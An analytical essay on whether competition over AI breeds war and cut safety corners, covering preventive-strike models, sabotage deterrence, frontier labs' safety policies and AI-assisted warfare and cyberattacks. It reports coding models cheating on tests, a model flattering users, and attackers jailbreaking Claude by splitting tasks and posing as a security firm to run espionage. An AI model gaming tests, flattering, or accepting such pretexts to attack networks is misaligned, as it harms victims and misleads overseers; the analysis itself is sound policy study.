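War is expensive, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained why they may fail when one is about to become much stronger.

Suppose two states divide a territory that yields 100 this year and 100 next year. If they fought now, state A would have a 70% chance of winning, the winner would take everything for both years, and each side would lose 10 in the war. Fighting is therefore worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to A, and 50 to state B. If they agreed that A would get 70 each year, A would have 140 and B would have 60, so both would be better off at peace.

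But B is about to acquire a weapon that will cut A's chance of winning to 20%. Next year A could expect only 20 − 10 = 10 from a war, so B will have no reason to give it more than that. Even if B gave up everything this year, A would end with 110, less than the 130 it expects from attacking now. B would promise to keep giving A its 70, but once B has the weapon, nobody can make it keep the promise. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

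The reason for war disappears if the change in power is small or war does enough damage. If A's chance of winning fell only to 50%, A could get up to 140 by waiting. If each side lost 50 in a war instead of 10, attacking now would bring A only 90, and B could offer it more than that. A war between nuclear powers would do far more harm than most disputes are worth, and Fearon doubts that even general AI would free a state from that danger.

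### Strikes on weapons programmes

States have attacked nuclear programmes several times to prevent a rival from getting the bomb. Four of the best-known attacks had very different results:

| Attack | Effect on the programme | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Israel on Iraq, 1981** | Destroyed the Osirak reactor | Iraq began a secret programme to build a bomb by another route |
| **Israel on Syria, 2007** | Destroyed an almost finished reactor | Syria did not retaliate or rebuild it |
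| **Stuxnet computer worm on Iran, around 2009–2010** | Broke about 1,000 centrifuges, for a delay of perhaps one or two years at most | Iran replaced them and enriched more uranium |
| **Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025** | Badly damaged the main enrichment sites; early American estimates of the delay ran from months to about two years | Iran fired missiles at Israel and an American base, and suspended cooperation with inspectors |

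Iraqi sources suggest that the attack on Osirak, the usual example of a successful strike, had mixed results. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that it forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path, but also led Saddam Hussein to start Iraq's first dedicated weapons programme. Ten years after the attack, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections after it stopped the programme.

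Syria gave up more easily, possibly because it had depended on North Korean help and had few experts of its own. Israel also said nothing in public about the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government to ignore. A strike therefore seems to work best against a state that can't rebuild what it loses. The United States and China could both rebuild a damaged data centre, and both have thousands of people who know how to train a model.

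None of these targets had nuclear weapons. The closest precedent for a strike between great powers is an American attack on China's nuclear programme that never took place. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note in a 2025 paper on superintelligence that the United States seriously considered crippling the programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Eight years later President Nixon visited Beijing to improve relations. American officials had overestimated how dangerous a nuclear-armed China would be, and a preventive war would have been a terrible mistake.

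### Preventive attacks on AI

A state that wanted to stop a rival's AI programme could bomb data centres or chip factories, cut off their electricity, corrupt the models, or bribe or kill researchers. Karl Mueller, whose chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues lists these methods, considers a preventive attack the path to war most relevant to a race for general AI. But a race would cause a war only if it gave leaders a new reason to attack and deterrence failed. Mueller sees no reason for deterrence to work less well over AI than over anything else, unless leaders believe AI has made the world much more dangerous.

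Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also think war is unlikely. They expect it to be more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly on general AI than to prevent one. The divided-territory example suggests one reason. A state with only a 40% chance of winning a war today would expect just 70 from attacking, so B could buy it off with this year's income even if its chances were about to fall to zero. A state with a monopoly is at the height of its power, and may believe it can win now but not later.

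Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, gives reasons to think the change in power would be smaller than leaders fear. Even a perfect strategist sometimes loses to an unpredictable enemy. A new military AI would probably have blind spots that enemies could find. No amount of intelligence would get tanks through a well-prepared defence without heavy losses. In Ukraine, both sides have countered better drones with jamming and nets. Weisiger concludes that preventive war over AI is unlikely unless leaders believe much stronger claims about what it can do.

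Leaders may well believe exaggerated claims about the military power of general AI. Mueller argues that leaders' expectations matter more for stability than the actual speed of progress. He points to Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders thought peace would be worse. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power of general AI. The US government has limited control over such claims, because AI companies attract investors by promising that their products will change everything.

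Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack, and each has a drawback:

- **Protection** makes an attack likely to fail, but a rival can look for whatever remains unprotected. If an attack costs almost nothing, as a cyberattack might, a small chance of success is enough to make it worth trying.
- **Threats of punishment** work only if the victim can tell who attacked it. A state that is losing the race may also accept damage to its own AI industry in return for greater damage to the leader's.
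- **Reassurance** makes peace more attractive, for instance through shared technology, but it can help a rival to catch up, and a country that is racing hard will find it difficult to look harmless.

A country can make itself harder to attack without threatening anyone by getting better at tracing cyberattacks or by spreading its computing across more sites. These measures cost money and reduce efficiency, so private companies may not take them without government pressure.

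Mueller also assumes that wars do not start by accident. He considers the historical evidence for this strong, but it comes from wars in which people made the decisions. It is a weaker guide to a crisis in which automated systems act before leaders can.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. A state that tries to build superintelligence before anyone else endangers its rivals if it loses control of the system, and could dominate them if it keeps control. Its rivals will therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expects this won't start it. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

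The rivals would start by spying, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would often require only an unknown flaw in an employee's phone. They could then secretly spoil a training run, openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, bomb the data centre itself, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. The builder could hardly protect itself, because no current defence stops hypersonic missiles. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

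Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already exists but needs maintenance. They recommend that each side know what the other is prepared to do, and that both build data centres far from cities. They also want states to agree not to fortify the data centres, as the superpowers agreed in the ABM Treaty to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles. The threat of sabotage would then give states a reason to accept inspections, which would show that a data centre was only running ordinary services.

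Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a serious proposal, partly because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other. But sabotage is a much weaker threat than nuclear destruction. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the state that builds it, and sabotage would set the state back 10 in ruined chips and lost time. The state will try to build it unless it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above 91%. If the response were a nuclear war in which the state lost 1,000, a 10% chance of war would be enough to stop it. MAIM therefore works only if sabotage almost never fails, and sabotage has to succeed again each time the builder repairs the damage.

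A rival could make the threat stronger by promising to bomb the data centres or attack other targets. But carrying out that threat would risk war with a nuclear power, so the builder might not believe it. Mueller argues that a threat is generally less credible when carrying it out would badly hurt the state that made it. He thinks nuclear threats are an exception only because even a small chance of nuclear use is terrifying. He adds that crippling the large and scattered American AI industry by force would take much more than a few precise strikes with low casualties.

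Secret sabotage is safer for the attacker but a poor way to send a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend attacks that leave few traces and note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide them. A company whose training run fails for no clear reason will look for a bug and start again, without concluding that a foreign government has warned it to stop.

The proposal also lacks a clear trigger. Satellites can see a nuclear launch, but no comparable event marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no human involvement, as distinct from research in which AI merely assists people. A company could move from assisted research to recursion over many months, in the same buildings and on the same chips that serve its customers.

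Governments could name a red line in advance, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Mueller warns that an explicit line lets a rival safely go right up to it, and that leaders dislike promises that remove their freedom to choose. If the line stays vague, a state may attack a project that its owner thought was permitted, or wait until it is too late for sabotage to work.

These problems matter well before anyone builds superintelligence. If MAIM works as intended, states spend the years before general AI breaking into each other's companies and preparing to attack each other's data centres and power supplies. An attack prompted by a false alarm could do serious damage even if the project it stopped would never have succeeded, especially if the data centre also served hospitals and banks. The targeted state, seeing no reason for the attack, might think a war had begun.

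## How AI firms have behaved under competition

Companies build the most advanced AI, so their conduct is the best available test of whether competition makes developers less careful. A company under competitive pressure might test its models less, secure them poorly, weaken its promises or release a dangerous model early. It might also do these things without a rival, out of optimism or a need for revenue.

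### Shorter tests and weak security

In September 2025 Miles Brundage, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, pointed to two signs that AI companies were already cutting corners. One was that outsiders had less time to test models before release. According to the companies' system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, external testing lasted from a few days to a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held a model back for many months.

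Companies may need less time to test models because they have become better at it. Brundage accepts this as part of the explanation, but argues that better testing should also have caught more faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and reports emerged that Anthropic's Claude Code and other programming tools cheated on coding problems. This evidence is suggestive at best, because by 2025 far more people were using these models for far more tasks, and more faults would have come to light even if testing had stayed the same.

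Brundage's other sign was weak information security. Experts at RAND had found that the leading companies were years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state hackers, but those companies thought they would build extremely capable systems within months or years. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google in 2024.

Competition gives AI companies a reason to skimp on security, because strict security slows research, but it also gives them more secrets worth protecting. Companies are most likely to neglect the harm that a stolen model would do to outsiders.

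The length of pre-release testing became a less useful measure in 2026, because some evaluators began working inside a company for longer periods. In September, Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would give outside evaluators about the same access as its own risk assessors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on unusually deep access of this sort. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

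Competition therefore limited the public's access to information more than the evaluators'. The redactions may have helped safety, since publishing a faster way to build AI would speed up every developer. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic recommends stronger security for the AI industry than it promises to maintain itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. One entry covers AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, with consequences at least as bad as those of Covid-19. Anthropic recommends that such systems have security roughly at RAND's "SL4", a standard meant to stop most operations by the most capable states. It promises only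 that its own protections will be at least as strong as the ones it already has.

Those existing protections have a significant gap, because in May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring them to cover sophisticated insiders and employees working for a foreign state. It argued that the main danger at that level came from users who got around a model's safeguards, not from thieves. Eight days later it announced that the protections were in place. The argument may be right, but a company that has trouble meeting a standard has an obvious reason to accept arguments for loosening it.

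### Promises that depend on rivals

Brundage also noted that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax safeguards if other developers did so. Such a clause is a conditional strategy, like a grim trigger. It can deter rivals from cutting their safety standards, but it can also give every company an excuse to cut its own as soon as one does.

Anthropic has since made its promises depend much more on its rivals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, but allowed an exception if a rival was careless. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments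 "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

In its current policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

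This is unusually direct evidence for the prediction, because the company named competition as a reason for promising less. It isn't conclusive, since a company would rather blame its rivals than its own wish for revenue. Anthropic also rewrote the policy because it had found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

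In place of the pledge, the policy has three promises that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic is ahead, and clearly no rival will soon have such a model** | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
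| **Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument** | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| **A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Aschenbrenner's case for racing depends on the leader keeping the first promise, which is to use a lead to slow down. But none of the three promises requires a delay in a close race where even one rival is careless, or is careful but can't show it. Such races are probably the usual situation, and many of the models of racing predict that they create the most pressure to cut safety. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases, which leaves it free to decide either way.

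The new wording also shifts the burden of proof. Suppose two companies are both careful, and each has a 70% chance of finding convincing evidence that the other is, and otherwise finds only unclear evidence. If each relaxes its safeguards only when it sees the other do so, both stay careful. But if each delays only when it has convincing evidence that the other is careful, both delay only 49% of the time. A company that needed such evidence about four rivals would have it only 24% of the time.

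The older kind of clause also has a weakness, since a rival can exploit it by hiding its carelessness. The new kind at least gives careful companies a reason to make their precautions visible. Which kind works better depends on how easily companies can check on each other, and the redactions in METR's assessment suggest that such checks are still hard.

A company that writes its own thresholds can revise them as it approaches them. Anthropic changed its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold isn't met if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic said that steady progress is a reason to expect the same trend to continue, and that the threshold was meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better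 AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

### Restricting Mythos, then releasing its successor

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so much better at hacking than earlier ones that the company didn't release it to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

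The April decision counts against the simplest version of the prediction, since Anthropic kept a very marketable product from most of its customers. The June release is harder to interpret, because the company may have solved enough of the problem in two months or may no longer have been willing to wait.

Better safeguards allowed Anthropic to release the model in June. They were meant to keep its most dangerous abilities from ordinary users, so the public did not get the same thing that the company had held back in April. The selected organisations, unlike those outside the programme, had also had a two-month head start on repairing their software, so an attacker with the same model could have done less damage to them.

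The safeguards don't explain why the release came so soon. In June the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This suggests that Anthropic could have waited somewhat longer without falling behind, although its nearest rival may have been less than seven months behind.

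Revenue may have mattered as much as rivalry, since even a monopolist would have lost money every week that Fable 5 stayed off the market. Competition made each week of waiting more expensive, so its most likely effect was an earlier release. Blaming competition for any harm from the model would require showing that a later release would have had better safeguards or that the victims would have been better prepared.

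### Proposals to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or keeping the most advanced AI in step with safety work. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh also describe an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

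*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the September plan. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace together, and the United States would seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Amodei opposes a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The plan is therefore meant to slow the race without giving up the American lead.

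In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits on their models, using perplexity as a shared measure. On 30 November Altman and Brockman followed with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

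Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gives the correct word a probability of one in three has a perplexity of 3, so a lower number is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call loss.

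On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own loss figures and an offer to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

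A company could, for example, end the first stage just short of the limit and use the computing power it saved for the second. Its perplexity would stay within the limit, but its finished model would be much more capable. Perplexity also depends on the test text. OpenAI measured it on its own code, so another company's score on different text would not be directly comparable.

These are serious problems for a binding limit, which would need several measures, including some taken after reinforcement learning. They matter less for an early warning. If loss at several companies suddenly began to fall much faster, governments would know that something important had changed, even without an exact ranking of the models.

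### Whom pacing would protect

Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Some of the rules under discussion could have this effect. An audit or a team of embedded evaluators might cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, and would take a far larger share of its budget. Established companies that agreed to slow down could also save money on research while their customers had no better product to switch to, much as members of a cartel benefit from restricting output.

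The strength of this objection depends on the type of limit. Suppose the leading company has a capability score of 100 and a newcomer has 80. A rule that let both add only five points a year would preserve the leader's advantage indefinitely. A rule that stopped everyone at 100 until safety improved would let the newcomer catch up. OpenAI's proposed limits are closer to the second rule, and so is the pacing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader waits for its rival.

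Amodei's proposed "speed limit" would also fall mainly on the leaders. It would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. In its current policy, Anthropic also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. These details weaken the objection, though lobbying could change them before any proposal becomes law. Pacing would be profitable for some companies, but that doesn't show the danger is invented, because a company can also gain from a rule the public needs.

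### What the companies have changed

Amodei's 30 November essay also reported that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It was prepared to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

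*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the company's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it (*Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, Slashdot, 2026).

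Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long. Two weeks would give researchers some time to study a new model, but the company could still use its older models to speed up research in the meantime.

Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a leading company slowing down on its own, and none of the promises in its policy clearly required it. It happened despite competition, which a strict prisoner's dilemma predicts would have prevented it. The delay may have hurt the company less than it seemed to. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors did not appear to consider the delay a serious loss. But share prices move for many reasons, and a single day's rise is weak evidence that safety is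 profitable.

Anthropic was also under public pressure. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, less than two weeks earlier, and several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company. Its leaders may have slowed down because they were worried about the next model, the company's reputation, or both. Their motive matters to whether the restraint will last, because a company that slows down in response to protests may speed up again when public attention fades.

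Little of this binds Anthropic in future. Its policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed the July version as current. In October it promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

In another small change in conduct, OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged loss figures, which laboratories rarely publish. Kaplan described Anthropic's disclosure as a response in kind to OpenAI's. Each company gave its rival some information about its hidden progress without having to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such openness makes pacing easier to sustain.

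Competition can also raise safety standards. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and gives recruitment as an example. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The claim is plausible, though Amodei has a strong incentive to make it. By 2025 all three leading companies had published safety frameworks, which is consistent with a race to the top, but all three frameworks also allowed weaker safeguards if rivals relaxed theirs.

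Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that while Anthropic sets standards for its rivals, it also pulls them into a race towards superintelligence, and that its standards are still far too low. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can influence others to some extent without leading. Leading in order to influence rivals therefore makes sense only if the practices they copy reduce the danger by more than the extra speed increases it.

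Some safety work has clearly improved during the race. Anthropic planned to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method was meant to be at least as good as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reported that it had finished in October. The arms-race prediction could still be right, because safety work can grow every year and still fall further behind the capabilities it is supposed to control. Anthropic's decision to delay a model until its security and alignment improved suggests that its leaders thought safety was falling behind.

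### Keeping a dangerous discovery secret

On 5 December, rivals OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are keeping their methods secret, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026).

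Each company gave up a chance to publish a spectacular result before its rival, but publishing the methods would also have put at risk its own systems and those of its customers and its government. Both companies are now hurrying to move their systems to newer standards, which the weaknesses don't affect, by the middle of 2027 instead of several years later. Keeping quiet was therefore probably best for each company whatever the other did. The episode shows that the two can coordinate quickly when their interests agree, but it provides little evidence about whether either would accept a real disadvantage.

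OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses separately, within months of each other. They have agreed to withhold their methods, which is a much smaller sacrifice for them than withholding the models. This secrecy can only delay discovery by others. A third laboratory with a similar model could probably find the weaknesses too, and the companies' statement acknowledges that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. The delay gives other organisations time to replace vulnerable systems, but how much time depends partly on when someone releases a model that can repeat the discovery.

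## What rivalry between states has cost so far

States compete over AI mainly in war, cyber operations and trade, and some harm is well documented in all three. A race is to blame for a harm only if the harm would not have happened without a rival, falls on others, and would have been avoided by mutual restraint. Much of the documented harm fails at least one of these tests.

### Drones in Ukraine

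Many armed forces already use AI in weapons or in choosing targets. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 examples from public information for 2019 to 2024, and armed forces had deployed 14 of them. The 14 include the Saker Scout, a small Ukrainian drone, and the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target and can reportedly find it without a pilot's help.

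In most Ukrainian attack drones that use AI, a pilot still chooses the target on a screen, and software only steers the final approach. But in October 2023 David Hambling reported in New Scientist that the developers of the Saker Scout drone said it could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had carried out attacks on a small scale without human oversight.

Armies adopted this software because of jamming. By 2023 pilots on both sides were flying cheap drones by radio, using live video from the drone's camera. Both sides then put jammers on vehicles and in trenches, which cut the radio link as a drone came close. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, 2025) puts the success rate of manually flown drones at 10% to 20%.

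Engineers found two ways round the jammers. Some drones trail an optical fibre that carries the signal, a design Russia introduced in large numbers in 2024 and Ukraine copied. Others carry software that locks on to the image of the target and keeps steering towards it after the link fails. Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate to about 70–80%. Soldiers responded with nets over roads, smoke, decoys, shotguns and small drones that ram other drones. Some of those interceptors now use guidance software too.

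A rough calculation shows why neither army could ignore the software. If a drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. If software adds $100 to the price and raises the hit rate to 75%, each hit costs $800. An army without the software would pay about four times as much per hit as an enemy that used it.

Rivalry clearly set the pace of drone development. But mutual restraint may never have been an option, because Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and uses drones partly to compensate. Its government might well prefer a drone race to a war without drones. If so, Downs and colleagues would call this deadlock, and better verification wouldn't end it.

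According to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, up from 226 killed and 1,528 injured in 2024. Most of these drones had a pilot who could see the victims. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian drone units had deliberately attacked civilians in and around Kherson. Better target-recognition software would not have saved those people, because the attacks were deliberate.

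Guidance software adds one danger, because the pilot can't call off an attack after the link fails, even if a civilian car drives into view or the target turns out to be an ambulance. Neither army publishes figures on such errors, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 577 deaths, if any, resulted from them.

### Target lists in Gaza

The most detailed public account of errors in AI-assisted targeting concerns Gaza. *'Lavender'* (2024), an article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system of that name, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. The army had approved its use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% correct.

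If the same rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man. Officers also said that, in the first weeks, the army accepted the deaths of 15 to 20 civilians in a strike on a single junior militant.

The Israeli army disputes much of this. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and says analysts examine every target independently. The interviews can't show how many people died because of a wrong rating, since the army did not attack everyone on the list, and correct ratings also led to strikes that killed bystanders.

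If the officers' account is even roughly right, AI-assisted targeting in Gaza caused severe harm. Four strikes that each reached the lower limit would have killed 60 civilians. But this harm fails the first test, because Hamas had no comparable system and Israel wasn't hurrying to stay ahead of another state's AI. The officers described pressure from their own commanders to produce more targets. People decided how long to check a name and how many bystander deaths to allow, and the software let them apply those decisions to tens of thousands of people.

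### What haste adds to war

No army has published a comparison of a rushed system with a well-tested one in the same war, which we would need to measure the harm from hurried deployment. There is some evidence, though, of the faults that more testing might reveal. Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), for Bloomberg, reports on the American army's experience with Maven, a system that finds objects in images. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and less than 30% for Maven in snow.

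Simmons-Edler and colleagues explain why such gaps are easy to miss. Engineers often adjust a system repeatedly until it does well in one testing ground, such as a temperate part of Europe. It may then do badly in the tropics, even if its training data included tropical scenes. Operators can't easily inspect how a model reaches its outputs, so they may not notice the problem until it has made several mistakes.

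A race makes this worse if it cuts short the trials in snow. But an army under attack is also short of time, whether or not its enemy has AI. Kempkey and colleagues think that smaller wars could push armed forces to field AI that they can't control well. They think this depends on whether safety measures greatly reduce speed or capability, and whether commanders value these more than reliability. Commanders often prefer reliability, because an unreliable weapon can kill their own soldiers.

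Other countries can also learn from wars. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the data began in 1946. They also describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that governments may seek out conflicts to test AI weapons. That is possible, but no known war began for this reason.

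Some knowledge of drone warfare reaches criminals. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to the cartels later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, though the increase had begun before those reports. So far, according to Kempkey and colleagues, human skill has spread rather than AI. These attacks aren't an example of great-power competition in military AI arming criminals, though that may eventually happen.

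### AI agents in cyberattacks

In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it believes was the first large cyberattack that ran without much human involvement. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the attack with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers picked about 30 companies and government agencies and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack them. To get past Claude's safeguards, they split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping a security firm test its defences.

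Claude then searched the targets' networks, wrote code to exploit their weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the hackers couldn't rely on everything it reported.

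A year later, attackers no longer had to build such a system themselves. In July 2026 a Chinese security engineer released ARTEX, a free program that lets almost any language model direct a team of hacking agents. Its stated purpose was to help organisations test their defences. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that, from September, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese government used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. Most attempts failed, but the group gained lasting access to many victims' cloud systems, in several cases within three hours of choosing the target.

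The group also stole credentials from ConnectWise, a software company whose backup service can reach its customers' data. It used them to try to sign in to those customers' systems, making up to 2,900 attempts a minute. On 11 October, more than 111,000 attempts failed, which would take less than 40 minutes at that speed. Nearly 98% of the activity hit accounts that were already locked, so much of the effort was useless, though an AI agent loses very little from a failed attempt.

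Accounts of the damage differ. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) states that the ConnectWise attack opened access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, while the version in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins. Microsoft described mostly failed attempts, which fits the weaker claim better. The Chinese foreign ministry had earlier denied knowing of any attacks that used ARTEX.

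Criminals use the same tool. The FBI says they attacked South Korean financial institutions for money and stole personal information on about 67,000 people. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that Amazon found groups linked to China stealing the keys that customers use to pay for AI models, then using those keys to run the agents that looked for more keys.

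### How large the rise has been

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), AI made attacks faster, cheaper, more thorough and more persistent, but the agency found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers exploited or the tools their agents used. The agents make a lot of noise on a network, which helps defenders detect them, though later programs may be quieter. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

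*Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count also includes breaches that don't, and a single attack on a shared supplier can lead many companies to file reports.

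On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure, governments and police around the world since at least October. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) presents ARTEX as one example of a broader move to largely automated attacks. "Super intelligence" in the title just means AI. An executive order requires the agency to use that term, as Skinner notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The FBI didn't name the attackers or the American agencies they had targeted.

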